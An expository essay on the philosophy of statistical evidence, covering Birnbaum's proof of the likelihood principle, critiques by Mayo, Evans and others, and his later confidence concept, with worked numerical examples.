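# Birnbaum's confidence concept of evidence and the error statistics of Mayo and Spanos

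## Tests, likelihoods and the question of what counts as evidence

Scientists often say that their data are evidence for or against a hypothesis, but statisticians and philosophers have never agreed on what that means. Evans (2024) observes in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* that no definition has met with general approval. Much of the disagreement is about whether a result's weight as evidence depends only on that result, or also on the results that the same method could have produced but did not, and so on how often the method leads people to wrong conclusions.

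In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum (1923–1976) argued for the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence from an experiment depends only on the probability each hypothesis gives to the observed result. By 1970 he had rejected the principle. According to *Allan Birnbaum, Philosophical Error Statistician* (2014), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, his reason was that it permits interpretations that can be seriously misleading with high probability. He proposed instead the confidence concept, which requires any notion of evidence to keep the probability of misleading interpretations low. Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos later developed a related view, error statistics. Its central measure is severity, which is roughly the probability that a test would have given a result less favourable to a claim if the claim were false.

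### One reading, two hypotheses

Suppose a chemist's meter gives one number for each water sample. For clean water, the readings follow a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1, the normal distribution N(0,1). For contaminated water, they follow the same curve centered on 3, N(3,1). The hypothesis under test, H0, is that the sample is clean, and the alternative, H1, is that it is contaminated. Both are simple hypotheses because each specifies one probability distribution for the data. "The average reading is above 0" would be a composite hypothesis because many distributions fit it. N(0,1) is also the sampling distribution of the reading under H0, which gives the probabilities of the possible readings if H0 is true.

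The chemist's rule is to reject H0 if the reading is above 1.5. If the water is clean, a high reading can still occur by chance and lead the chemist to reject H0 wrongly. The probability of that error, alpha, is the area under the N(0,1) curve to the right of 1.5, or 0.067. If the water is contaminated, a low reading can lead the chemist to keep H0 wrongly. The probability of that error, beta, is the area under the N(3,1) curve to the left of 1.5, which is also 0.067 because 1.5 lies halfway between the two means. The power of the test, the probability of rejecting H0 when H1 is true, is 1 − beta, or 0.933.

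Alpha and beta are pre-data error probabilities, which the chemist can work out from the design alone, before taking a reading. A cut-off of 2 would lower alpha to 0.023 but raise beta to 0.159. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared this choice to a court deciding whether it is more serious to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator has to strike the balance.

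Now the meter reads 2.5, and the chemist rejects H0. The p-value is the probability, under H0, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here that is the probability of a reading of 2.5 or more on clean water, about 0.006. It is also the smallest alpha at which the chemist could have rejected H0 on this reading. The p-value is a post-data quantity because it uses the observed result, but its calculation also includes readings that never occurred, such as 2.6 or 4.

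The likelihood of a hypothesis involves no such readings. It is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data, or, for a continuous quantity like this one, the height of its curve at the observed point. At 2.5 the N(0,1) curve has height 0.0175 and the N(3,1) curve 0.352. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio, which for any reading x in this example simplifies to

exp(−(x − 3)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(3x − 4.5).

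At x = 2.5 the likelihood ratio is e³, or about 20, so the reading was about twenty times as probable under H1 as under H0. If the mean could be any number, we can calculate a likelihood for each possible value, and the resulting curve is the likelihood function. It peaks at 2.5 because the data are most probable if the mean is 2.5, but 2.5 need not be the most probable mean.

| Reading | Rule with cut-off 1.5 | p-value | Likelihood ratio for H1 over H0 |
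|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | keep H0 | 0.081 | 0.74 |
| 1.6 | reject H0 | 0.055 | 1.35 |
| 2.5 | reject H0 | 0.006 | 20 |
| 4.0 | reject H0 | 0.00003 | 1,808 |

The likelihood ratio also has a place in the theory of error probabilities. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given alpha, the rule with the smallest beta is one that rejects H0 whenever the ratio passes some fixed value. The chemist's rule is of this kind, because the ratio is exactly 1 at the cut-off of 1.5. Everyone in this dispute accepts calculating the ratio, but they disagree about what it means for the one reading in hand.

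The ratio only compares the two hypotheses, so it can strongly favour one that also fits the data badly. A reading of 8 would favour H1 over H0 by nearly 300 million to one, yet even on contaminated water a reading that high has a probability of about three in ten million. Most people would start to doubt the meter. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, would not accept the chemist's pair as a proper test. They require H0 and H1 to cover every value that the model allows, for instance "the mean is at most 0" against "the mean is above 0", and they object that critics of testing rely on artificial comparisons between two points. The pair still illustrates the definitions most clearly, though real problems seldom look like it.

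If the chemist wants to estimate the mean rather than choose between 0 and 3, the usual tool is a confidence interval. Subtracting 1.96 from the reading and adding 1.96 to it gives the interval from 0.54 to 4.46. Whatever the true mean is, 95% of the intervals calculated this way will contain it. The 95% describes the method. The true mean either lies between 0.54 and 4.46 or it does not, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains, it makes no sense to say that it lies there with a certain frequency. The interval also contains exactly those means that a two-sided test (one that counts departures in either direction) would not reject at an alpha of 0.05, which include 3 but not 0.

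None of these numbers is the probability that the water is contaminated. To get that, the chemist needs a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the reading. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability after the reading. In terms of odds it takes a simple form:

P(H1 | x) / P(H0 | x) = [P(H1) / P(H0)] × [P(x | H1) / P(x | H0)],

or posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. If half of all samples are contaminated, prior odds of 1 to 1 become odds of 20 to 1, and the probability of contamination is about 0.95. If only one sample in a hundred is contaminated, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same reading of 2.5 leaves the probability of contamination at about 0.17. The p-value is 0.006 in both cases.

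Here records of past samples could supply the prior, but most scientific hypotheses have no such records. Bayesians answer that a probability can also express a degree of belief, so any hypothesis can have one. Frequentists, who define probability as relative frequency in a series of repetitions, reply that a hypothesis is either true or false and has no frequency. They use alpha, beta and the p-value instead of a posterior, and the founders of frequentist testing disagreed bitterly about how to interpret these quantities.

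### Fisher's evidence and Neyman's behaviour

Ronald Fisher (1890–1962), who did much to make significance tests standard practice in research, read a small p-value as evidence against the hypothesis under test. He called the p-value a "rational and well-defined measure of reluctance" to accept a hypothesis, as quoted in San José State University's *The P-value*. He used no formal alternative hypothesis, so his tests had no beta or power. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson point out in *Evidence in Classical Statistics* that a Fisherian test can therefore yield evidence against H0, but never for it or for any particular rival.

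Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson began by doubting that improbability alone could count against a hypothesis. They took an example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, a group of stars that look close together in the sky. Even if so tight a grouping would be very improbable by chance, they did not think this was evidence of some other cause. When a quantity varies continuously, every exact value has probability zero, so every observation would be remarkable. (The chemist's 2.5 has probability zero whether the water is clean or contaminated.) They concluded that no test based on probability could by itself "provide any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis. They proposed instead a rule of behaviour that, over a long run of use, would seldom reject true hypotheses and would reject false ones often enough. Such a rule, they acknowledged, gives no information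 about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case.

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, divided the last phase of research into three steps, in which the scientist calls to mind the hypotheses that might apply, deduces their consequences and compares these with the data, and then decides to act in a certain way. He insisted that the last step is "an act of will", not reasoning. Belief does not determine the decision either, since a traveller convinced that the aeroplane will not crash may still buy insurance because the consequences of a crash matter too. On this behavioural interpretation, rejecting H0 means deciding to do something, such as publish a finding or run a different experiment next.

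Neyman applied the idea to Fisher's work. In one example, Fisher had analysed crosses of mice, found a p-value below 0.01, and written that "therefore the departures from proportionality are not fortuitous". Neyman replied that the conclusion does not follow, because a p-value that low would still appear about once in a hundred experiments if the model Fisher tested were exactly right. Fisher had taken a calculated risk and presented it as an inference. Neyman also found him too mechanical, because he rejected whenever p fell below a fixed 0.01 without considering the consequences of either kind of error. This charge is slightly odd, since Fisher himself wrote that no scientist keeps one fixed level of significance in all circumstances, but his worked examples give Neyman some grounds for it.

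Fisher had already attacked the phrase "inductive behaviour" in a 1955 paper. In its summary, reprinted in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2017), he rejected the attempt to treat the tests of scientific research as acceptance procedures that end in decisions. He blamed this on mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. He also objected to the idea of "errors of the second kind", whose probability is beta.

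It is hard to side wholly with either man. Neyman was right that 0.006 does not prove the water contaminated, but his account lets the chemist say very little about this particular sample. The rule rejects clean water 6.7% of the time, and that error rate is the same whether the reading is 1.6 or 4, although 4 looks like far better evidence of contamination. Mayo and Spanos call this the coarseness of Neyman–Pearson tests and count it among the main obstacles to using them for inference. They also note that Neyman was less strict in practice than in theory. When a test failed to reject H0, he wanted to know its power before anyone treated the failure as support for H0, which is already a question about what a particular result is worth.

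Textbooks mostly dealt with the quarrel by merging the two methods. Goodman (1993) argues that the merger turned the p-value into both an "observed error rate" and a measure of evidence, and that both readings are problematic. In the running example, a chemist who reports the p-value of 0.006 as an error rate is mistaken about the procedure, because the rule was to reject anything above 1.5, and that rule has an alpha of 0.067. Spanos (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing 1*, follows Mayo in holding that neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson had a coherent account of when data provide evidence for or against a hypothesis.

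### Same data, different plans

With a single reading from a single meter, the likelihood ratio and the p-value at least move together, since a higher reading makes a stronger case against H0 on both measures. They can diverge when two researchers collect the same data under different plans. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student claims he can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. H0 is that he is guessing, with a 1/2 probability of being right each time, and H1 is that his probability is 3/4. One researcher plans to serve six cups. Another plans to stop at the first mistake, or after six cups if there is none. The student gets five right and then one wrong, so both researchers have the same record.

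The probability of that record is 1/64 under H0 and 243/4096 under H1 for both researchers, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.8 in favour of H1. Both want to keep alpha below 0.05. Under the fixed plan, seven of the 64 possible sequences have five or more right answers, so a rule that rejects H0 on such results has an alpha of 7/64, or about 0.11. That is too high, so the first researcher cannot reject H0. Under the stopping plan, the only outcomes with five or more right answers are six right, and five right followed by the mistake. The rule's alpha is then 2/64, or about 0.03, so the second researcher rejects H0.

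This numerical example returns to the opening question of whether the two researchers have the same evidence. Under the likelihood principle they do because, as Mayo stresses, outcomes other than the observed one are irrelevant once the data are in. But a significance level depends on those other outcomes by definition.

Three schools disagree about what counts as evidence. Bayesians hold that data bear on a hypothesis by changing its probability from the prior to the posterior. Likelihoodists do without the prior. They hold that data favour whichever of two hypotheses made them more probable, and they measure the strength of that support by the likelihood ratio. Error statisticians hold that data are good evidence for a claim only if the method would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false.

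The two tea tasters' records provide the same evidence for a likelihoodist, and for a Bayesian whose prior does not depend on the sampling plan, but an error statistician may judge them differently. Birnbaum's 1962 paper startled readers because he derived the likelihoodist verdict on such cases from two premises that frequentists generally accept.

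## Birnbaum's argument for the likelihood principle

Birnbaum presented the argument in December 1961, at a special discussion meeting of the American Statistical Association, and published it in 1962. Giere (1977), in *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence*, points out that Birnbaum's basic axioms only state when two results have the same evidential meaning. Birnbaum did not define evidence or propose a way to measure it.

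Birnbaum wrote Ev(E, x) for the evidential meaning of the outcome x of an experiment E. He took an experiment to consist of the possible values of an unknown quantity θ (the parameter), the possible outcomes, and the probability of each outcome for each value of θ. In Giere's example, someone tosses a bent coin 50 times to find out its probability of heads, θ, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The outcomes are the numbers of heads from 0 to 50, and Ev(E, 40) is the evidential meaning of getting 40 heads. The equation Ev(E, x) = Ev(E′, y) means that a person who gets x from E should draw the same conclusions about θ as a person who gets y from E′. It does not specify how strong the evidence is or which value of θ it favours.

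### Sufficiency and conditionality

Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads. Nine heads can fall in 220 different orders, and once we know there were nine, each order has probability 1/220 whatever the coin's probability of heads, θ. The order therefore doesn't help us learn about θ. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, which means a summary of the data such that, once we know it, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on θ.

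Birnbaum's sufficiency principle, S, applies to an experiment E with a sufficient statistic t. If E′ is the same experiment with only the value of t recorded, then Ev(E, x) = Ev(E′, t(x)), so two outcomes of E with the same value of t have the same evidential meaning. The principle assumes that the statistical model is correct. If twelve coin tosses gave nine heads followed by three tails, we might doubt that the tosses were independent, and then their order would matter. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, treats checks of the model as outside the principle, so a statistician who makes them does not violate it.

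The second premise came from an example that Cox (1958) had made famous in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. A researcher tosses a fair coin to choose between two instruments for measuring θ. Readings from both are normally distributed with mean θ, but the standard deviation is 1 for the precise instrument and 1,000 for the imprecise one. H0 is that θ = 0, and the alternative is that θ > 0. The coin picks the imprecise instrument, which gives a reading of 1,600.

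On that instrument the reading is 1.6 standard deviations above 0, so the p-value is 0.055. But the researcher could also calculate a p-value for the whole procedure, including the coin toss. If θ = 0, the precise instrument will practically never give a reading of 1,600, so the probability of a reading that high is half of 0.055, or about 0.027. With alpha at 0.05, the researcher would reject H0 if they averaged over both instruments, but would not reject it if they considered only the one in use. The averaged p-value is lower only because the coin could have picked the precise instrument. Cox, whom Mayo quotes, thought that this possibility "seems irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation" from a source we know.

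Birnbaum's conditionality principle, C, generalises this verdict. In a mixture experiment E, chance picks one of several component experiments without regard to θ. If it picks E1, which yields x, then under C, Ev(E, (E1, x)) = Ev(E1, x). Birnbaum glossed this as "the irrelevance of (component) experiments not actually performed". Many statisticians, including Fisher and Cox, had endorsed something like it. The principle looks harmless to a frequentist because it excludes only unperformed experiments, not unobserved outcomes of the experiment performed. The researcher with the imprecise instrument still gets 0.055 by considering readings that this instrument could have given but did not.

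### Nine heads and three tails

The likelihood principle, L, applies to an outcome x of E and an outcome y of E′, where both experiments concern the same θ. If the probability of x is c times the probability of y for every value of θ, where c is a positive constant, then L implies that Ev(E, x) = Ev(E′, y). Birnbaum described L as "the irrelevance of outcomes not actually observed".

As in the tea-tasting example, suppose two researchers get the same record under different plans. Both toss the same coin and get nine heads and three tails. One planned to toss exactly twelve times (the fixed plan). The other planned to toss until the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss (the stopping plan). H0 is that the coin is fair, θ = 1/2, and H1 is the composite hypothesis that θ is greater than 1/2.

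Under the fixed plan, the three tails could have fallen anywhere among the twelve tosses, so the probability of the result is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Under the stopping plan, the last toss has to be a tail and the other two can fall anywhere among the first eleven, so the probability is 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The fixed plan's probability is four times the stopping plan's for every θ, so under L the two researchers have the same evidence.

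Their p-values differ, though. For the fixed plan, a result at least as extreme means nine, ten, eleven or twelve heads, and the p-value is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073.

For the stopping plan it means nine or more heads before the third tail. That happens when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails, so the p-value is

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2048 = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033.

At the 0.05 level, only the researcher with the stopping plan rejects H0. Anyone who accepts L must conclude that p-values, confidence levels and standard errors do not measure evidence. The conflict is sharper when a researcher keeps sampling until the result looks significant, since under L this does not change the evidence either. Birnbaum wrote in 1968 that the principle was "incompatible with the main body of modern statistical theory and practice".

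Bayesians avoid this problem because the constants 220 and 55 cancel out of Bayes' theorem. Few other statisticians accepted L, so deriving it from S and C, which many of them did accept, mattered a great deal.

### The proof

The example of the two researchers with the coin shows how the proof works. Let E1 be the experiment with the fixed plan and E2 the experiment with the stopping plan. Their results, x* and y*, are both nine heads and three tails.

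A mixture experiment, Emix, uses a second, fair coin to decide whether to run E1 or E2. Each outcome of Emix consists of the plan that ran and its result. The fair coin halves the probability of each result, so (E1, x*) has probability 110θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and (E2, y*) has probability 27.5θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

The argument next uses a statistic T on the outcomes of Emix. T is the full outcome in every case except (E1, x*) and (E2, y*), where it is only "nine heads and three tails", without the plan. T is sufficient because, given this shared value, the probability that the fixed plan produced it is 110/137.5, or 0.8, whatever θ is. Once T is known, which plan ran is no more informative about θ than the order of the heads was earlier.

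The principles now apply as follows:

1. By conditionality, Ev(E1, x*) = Ev(Emix, (E1, x*)).
2. By sufficiency, Ev(Emix, (E1, x*)) = Ev(Emix, (E2, y*)), because T has the same value for both.
3. By conditionality, Ev(Emix, (E2, y*)) = Ev(E2, y*).

Therefore Ev(E1, x*) = Ev(E2, y*), as L requires. The proof works for any pair of results with proportional likelihoods. If the constant is c instead of 4, the probability that E1 produced the merged result is c/(1 + c), which still does not depend on θ. Conversely, anyone who accepts L must accept S and C as well, because outcomes that share a sufficient statistic have proportional likelihoods, and so do a result and the same result inside a mixture.

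A p-value must violate one of the steps. Which one depends on whether we average over both plans in the mixture, as in Cox's case, or use only the plan that was carried out.

| Result | p-value averaged over any mixture | p-value for the plan that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan alone | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Mixture, fixed plan ran | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| Mixture, stopping plan ran | 0.053 | 0.033 |
| Stopping plan alone | 0.033 | 0.033 |

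Each step of the proof equates one row with the next. The averaged p-value satisfies sufficiency but violates conditionality twice. The p-value for the plan that was carried out satisfies conditionality but violates sufficiency once, because it assigns 0.073 and 0.033 to two outcomes to which T gives the same value. Much of the later dispute is about whether that violation should concern a frequentist.

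The Bayesian statistician L. J. Savage, a discussant when Birnbaum presented the paper, called it "a landmark in statistics" and said it would be hard to name even a handful of comparable events in the subject's history. Savage regarded acceptance of L as a large step towards Bayesian inference. Birnbaum repeatedly refused to go further, and even his acceptance of L in 1962 was qualified.

### Can a frequentist use both premises on one result?

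Early critics tried to block the proof by narrowing its premises. Durbin (1970), in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation Between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, proposed that we may condition only on a function of the minimal sufficient statistic, the most condensed of the sufficient statistics. In Emix that statistic merges x* and y*, so we cannot always tell from it which plan was run. We therefore may not condition on the plan, and the conditionality steps of the proof fail.

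Durbin's restriction does not change Cox's conclusion about the two instruments, because the minimal sufficient statistic in that example shows which instrument gave the reading. But it has an odd effect on the example of the coin tossers. Suppose a researcher actually tosses a coin to choose between the two plans, gets the fixed plan, and then throws ten heads and two tails. Only the fixed plan could have produced that result, but the researcher still may not condition on the plan, because a different result, nine heads and three tails, could have come from either plan.

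In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed conditioning only on chance events that are really part of the experiment. This rules out Birnbaum's mixture, since no one tossed a coin to choose between the two researchers, and Birnbaum himself called the mixture hypothetical. In 1986 Michael Evans, Donald Fraser and Georges Monette traced the problem to how the sufficiency and conditionality principles are combined. We use sufficiency to discard the information about which plan ran as irrelevant, then rely on that same information when we apply conditionality.

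Mayo agrees with much of this, but she thinks amending the principles was a mistake, because defenders of L could dismiss the amendments as attempts to avoid the conclusion by any means. She keeps S and C and objects to how Birnbaum applies them. On her reading, conditionality has two parts. A researcher who knows which component experiment produced a result should assess the result by that experiment, and should not use the average over the mixture when the two assessments differ.

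Mayo argues that if we analyse y* as an outcome of Emix, using T, then x* and y* have the same implications, which for the p-value means 0.053 in both cases. If we follow conditionality, we must analyse y* by the stopping plan alone and get 0.033. Each analysis is legitimate on its own terms, but no one can apply both to the same result. The proof requires the two answers to be identical for every pair of results with proportional likelihoods. Mayo argues that assuming this amounts to assuming that L has no counterexamples, which makes the argument circular. Without the assumption, the argument rests on contradictory premises and is unsound. She concludes that a frequentist can hold both S and C and still assign the two researchers different p-values.

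*Statistical Science* printed Mayo's paper with six discussions and her rejoinder. In one of the discussions, *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, Evans (2014) found her argument similar to the one he had made with Fraser and Monette, and he did not think that either argument completely disposed of Birnbaum's theorem.

In *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, Peña and Berger (2017) agree that L does not follow from Mayo's versions of sufficiency and conditionality, and they explain why. They distinguish the output of a method, such as the p-value that a formula returns for Emix, from the conclusion that a person draws. Mayo's version of sufficiency concerns the output, and it is satisfied because the averaged p-value is 0.053 for both x* and y*. Her version of conditionality concerns the conclusion, for which the researcher uses 0.073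 or 0.033. Because the two principles concern different things, the proof cannot combine them to derive L.

Birnbaum's sufficiency principle, however, is about Ev, like his conditionality principle. A researcher who concludes 0.073 from one outcome of Emix and 0.033 from another with the same value of T violates it. S requires only that the two conclusions agree. It does not require calculating them from the distribution of T, although Mayo's account of the competing instructions suggests that it does.

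Peña and Berger seem to be right about the theorem. The definition that Giere quotes from the 1962 paper has Ev on both sides, and with that definition the three steps are valid. Mayo's objection is better read as a reason to reject a premise. If evidence depends on the sampling distribution of the experiment that ran, x* and y* were never equivalent, and a rule that equates them because they could have come from one mixture goes too far. Birnbaum later came close to this view, although he blamed conditionality, not sufficiency. In 1975 he wrote that he had stated conditionality as an unqualified equivalence, and that this had led to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He had noted in 1969 that statisticians had only ever used it in one direction in applications, from the mixture to the experiment that ran.

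### Evans and the chain of equivalences

Evans had meanwhile found what he considered a gap in the statement of the theorem. In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (2013), he treats each principle as a relation, a set of pairs of results. Two results stand in the relation S if sufficiency directly makes them equivalent, and C and L are defined in the same way for conditionality and likelihood. He then asks whether each relation is an equivalence relation. Among other things, an equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if it connects a to b and b to c, it also connects a to c.

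Many relations are not transitive. Student A may have shared one professor with student B, and B another with student C, although A and C had no professor in common. Evans's other example uses the whole numbers from 2 upwards and relates two numbers if they share a factor greater than 1, so 3 is related to 6 and 6 to 8, but 3 is not related to 8. We can make the relation transitive by adding every pair connected by a chain of related numbers. But any two numbers x and y both share a factor with their product xy, so the enlarged relation connects every number to every other and is no longer meaningful.

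Evans shows that S and L are equivalence relations, but that C and the union of S and C are not. The union is also smaller than L. For example, one person tosses a coin once and gets a head, while another tosses until the first head and gets it on the first toss. Both results have probability θ, so L relates them, but neither S nor C relates them directly. They become equivalent only through a chain that includes a further experiment, as in Birnbaum's proof. According to Evans, Birnbaum proved that L is the smallest equivalence relation that contains both S and C. A statistician who accepts S and C therefore arrives at L only by also accepting every further equivalence generated by chaining them, and Evans sees no good reason to accept these further equivalences.

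His main reason comes from an experiment in which C alone has awkward consequences. The experiment has two possible values of θ and four outcomes, which we can arrange in two rows and two columns.

| | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/4 |

Whatever the value of θ, the outcome falls in row 1 with probability 1/3 and in column 1 with probability 1/2. The row and the column are therefore both ancillary statistics, meaning that their distributions do not depend on θ. The coin in Cox's case is also ancillary. Evans's version of C, which is broader than the one for mixtures, lets us condition on any of them.

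Suppose the outcome is row 1, column 1, which supports θ = 1 over θ = 2 by a likelihood ratio of 2. Conditional on row 1, a method that always picks the better-supported value is right with probability 1/2 when θ = 1 and 3/4 when θ = 2. Conditional on column 1, the probabilities are 1/3 and 5/6. C makes the original result equivalent to both the result within row 1 and the result within column 1. Chaining these equivalences makes the two conditional results equivalent to each other, although their error rates differ. Evans thinks hardly any frequentist would agree that they contain the same information.

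Peña and Berger reply that Birnbaum's definition of Ev rules out this gap. He wrote Ev as a function, so if Ev(a) = Ev(b) and Ev(b) = Ev(c), then Ev(a) = Ev(c). Anyone who claims to hold the principles must therefore accept the equivalences that follow from applying them repeatedly. They agree that the table is a problem for frequentists who condition on any ancillary statistic they like. But the narrower C, which applies to mixtures, does not equate the two conditional results in the table, and together with S it still implies L.

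This reply is convincing as far as the theorem goes. Relations that consist in sharing something, such as having had the same professor, often fail to be transitive. But it is difficult to see how a could have the same evidence as b, and b the same as c, while a and c differ. A statistician who denies that the two ends of a chain have the same evidence should therefore reject one of its links. Evans's table gives a reason to reject the links that C supplies, at least when C is taken in its broad form, and in practice he has rejected them. In 2024 he recommended conditioning only on "stable" ancillary statistics, those that leave every other ancillary statistic ancillary when we condition on them. The resulting principle is an equivalence relation and does not lead to L. In his course lectures, *Theory of Statistical Inference*, Evans (2026) still makes his original complaint that the step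 from a relation to its transitive extension needs a justification.

### A computer-checked theorem

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota published a version of the theorem in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* in September 2026. They checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, which leaves little room for doubt about the mathematics. They wrote the formal proofs with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The code also verifies counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's 2013 paper.

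They state the theorem in terms of statistical procedures. A procedure is any rule that assigns an output, or a set of outputs, to each result, such as a p-value, an estimate, a confidence region or a posterior probability. A procedure respects C if it gives the same output for any two results that C connects, and likewise for S and L. They prove that a procedure respects C if and only if it respects L. Every such procedure also respects S, but if θ has at least two possible values, some procedures respect S and not L.

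The p-value is one of them, as their simple example shows. In one experiment, a result has probability 0.1 under H0 and 0.2 under H1. In another, a result has probability 0.2 under H0 and 0.4 under H1. Each experiment has only one other possible outcome, which favours H0. The likelihood ratio for H1 over H0 is 2 in both cases, but the p-values are 0.1 and 0.2.

The proof needs only C, not S, as Evans, Fraser and Monette had already argued in 1986. The new paper gives a chain of four uses of C. For the two coin-tossing researchers, the chain uses an experiment M1 that runs the fixed plan with probability 1/10 and otherwise yields one of two invented outcomes, u and v. The probability of u is chosen so that "x* or u" has probability exactly 1/2 for every θ. This is possible because x* has probability 22θ⁹(1 − θ)³ in M1, which is always well below 1/2.

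M1 now has two ancillary statistics, whether the fixed plan ran and whether the outcome was one of x* and u. Conditioning on the fixed plan having run recovers E1. Conditioning on "x* or u" gives an experiment H with two outcomes, where x* has probability 44θ⁹(1 − θ)³. We build M2 the same way from the stopping plan, but run that plan with probability 4/10 to make up for its smaller likelihood. Conditioning on "y* or u" then gives the same H. So C connects x* in E1 to x* in M1, then to an outcome of H, then to y* in M2, and then to y* in E2.

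The construction also makes it easier to see what a frequentist might refuse. Conditioning on whether the fixed plan ran is sensible, for the same reason as in Cox's case. The case for conditioning on "x* or u" is much less clear, because this event combines a real result with an invented one and exists only because someone adjusted the probabilities to make it ancillary. Kalbfleisch's restriction would exclude it. But that doesn't settle the matter, because Birnbaum's original proof uses only an ordinary mixture, which someone could actually run.

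Lincovil Curivil and Patriota prove all this for finite models, in which θ has finitely many possible values and each experiment has finitely many outcomes. This excludes the stopping plan, because the third tail might take any number of tosses to arrive. The exclusion makes little difference, because if we cap the plan at a thousand tosses and restrict θ to a long list of values, the theorem covers the two researchers and their p-values are still 0.073 and 0.033.

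The paper leaves open whether a single function Ev, defined for all results of all experiments, is the right way to represent conditionality. Adopting such a function makes the chaining automatic. Sture Holm and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen had earlier suggested an alternative, ordering results by how informative they are. Conditioning would then improve the evidence, or at least not worsen it, whereas under Birnbaum's C it leaves the evidence the same. This ordering fits the one-directional use that Birnbaum had noticed in applications. A step from worse to better does not hold in reverse, so the chain from x* to y* would break at the mixture. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota leave this version to future work.

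### Whether frequentists must accept the premises

The theorem is valid under Birnbaum's definitions, so a frequentist who wants to keep p-values as measures of evidence has to give up part of S or C. How much this matters depends on what the frequentist wants statistics to do.

Those who follow Neyman and see a test as a rule of behaviour lose little by rejecting C, because they have no strong reason to accept it. Peña and Berger describe a factory that regularly tests whether a production line has drifted out of adjustment, using whichever of two measuring instruments is free. The company has worked out that it should keep the overall alpha at 0.05. Suppose that a drift shifts the reading by one standard deviation on the old instrument and by six on the new one, and that each is free half the time. If the company follows C and sets alpha at 0.05 on each instrument, it detects a drift with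 an average probability of 0.63. If it sets alpha at 0.099 on the old instrument and 0.001 on the new one, the overall alpha is still 0.05, but the average power rises to 0.69. Because the factory runs the test repeatedly, and false alarms and missed drifts cost money, it should ignore C. Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano take a similar view in their textbook on Neyman–Pearson testing, writing that the choice between conditional and unconditional probabilities depends on the context.

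A researcher who wants to know what one reading shows about θ cannot answer in this way. Cox's objection to averaging over an instrument that no one used is hard to resist, and Mayo, who wants error probabilities to bear on the case in hand, accepts it fully. She must therefore use the p-values in the right-hand column of the earlier table, which violate sufficiency as Birnbaum defined it. The violation seems tolerable. The usual reason for accepting sufficiency is that details such as the order of the tosses are noise, but someone who thinks that evidence depends on the method does not regard the researcher's plan as noise. However, this reply assumes that evidence depends on the method, which contradicts L. It shows that the error statistician's position is consistent, but it gives a likelihoodist no reason to adopt it.

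In 2015 the philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof of L that, as Evans acknowledges, avoids some of the objections to Birnbaum's. Gandenberger sees little hope for frequentists in trying to show that either proof is unsound, but he doubts that the proofs are good objections to frequentist methods. L is a claim about when two results are equivalent as evidence, and a person could accept it and still prefer methods that seldom lead to error, even if those methods do not track evidence. Gandenberger therefore treats control of error as a possible reason for using a method, not as part of what evidence is. Birnbaum had come to think that it was part of the concept of evidence, and he gave up L so that he could include it.

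## The confidence concept of evidence

Birnbaum gave up the likelihood principle within a few years of publishing his argument for it in 1962, but he took much longer to work out a replacement. Giere traces that replacement, the confidence concept, back to the 1962 paper, where Birnbaum discussed "intrinsic confidence methods", a way of reading standard tests and intervals in terms of likelihood ratios. Birnbaum did not state the concept explicitly until 1977, in his last paper.

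### From the 1964 manuscript to the 1977 paper

In 1964 Birnbaum wrote "The Anomalous Concept of Statistical Evidence", which he never published. In it he required that no true hypothesis should have a high probability of facing strong evidence against it, and he argued that this requirement conflicts with conditionality. Since he thought most statisticians wanted both, he concluded that no precise and adequate concept of evidence exists, "and none can exist", because the minimum conditions that people plausibly expect of one are incompatible. Jinn (2014) quotes this conclusion in *Toward Error-Statistical Principles of Evidence in Statistical Inference*.

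Birnbaum described a trilemma. He held that only Bayesian theories are complete, but that no one had adequately explained what a prior probability means in scientific research. In his view, the likelihood and error-probability approaches each contain something essential, but each is incomplete and they contradict each other. Mayo (2014) notes in *Rejoinder* that in 1968 Birnbaum was still willing to call the likelihood principle plausible, but only in the simplest case, where the parameter has two possible values.

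The term "confidence concept" comes from a 1969 essay that Birnbaum wrote for a volume honouring the philosopher Ernest Nagel. He was looking for a concept of evidence that was neither Bayesian nor a theory of decisions, and that scientists could recognise in their own practice. He admitted that he had not found one and did not even have consistent criteria for judging candidates.

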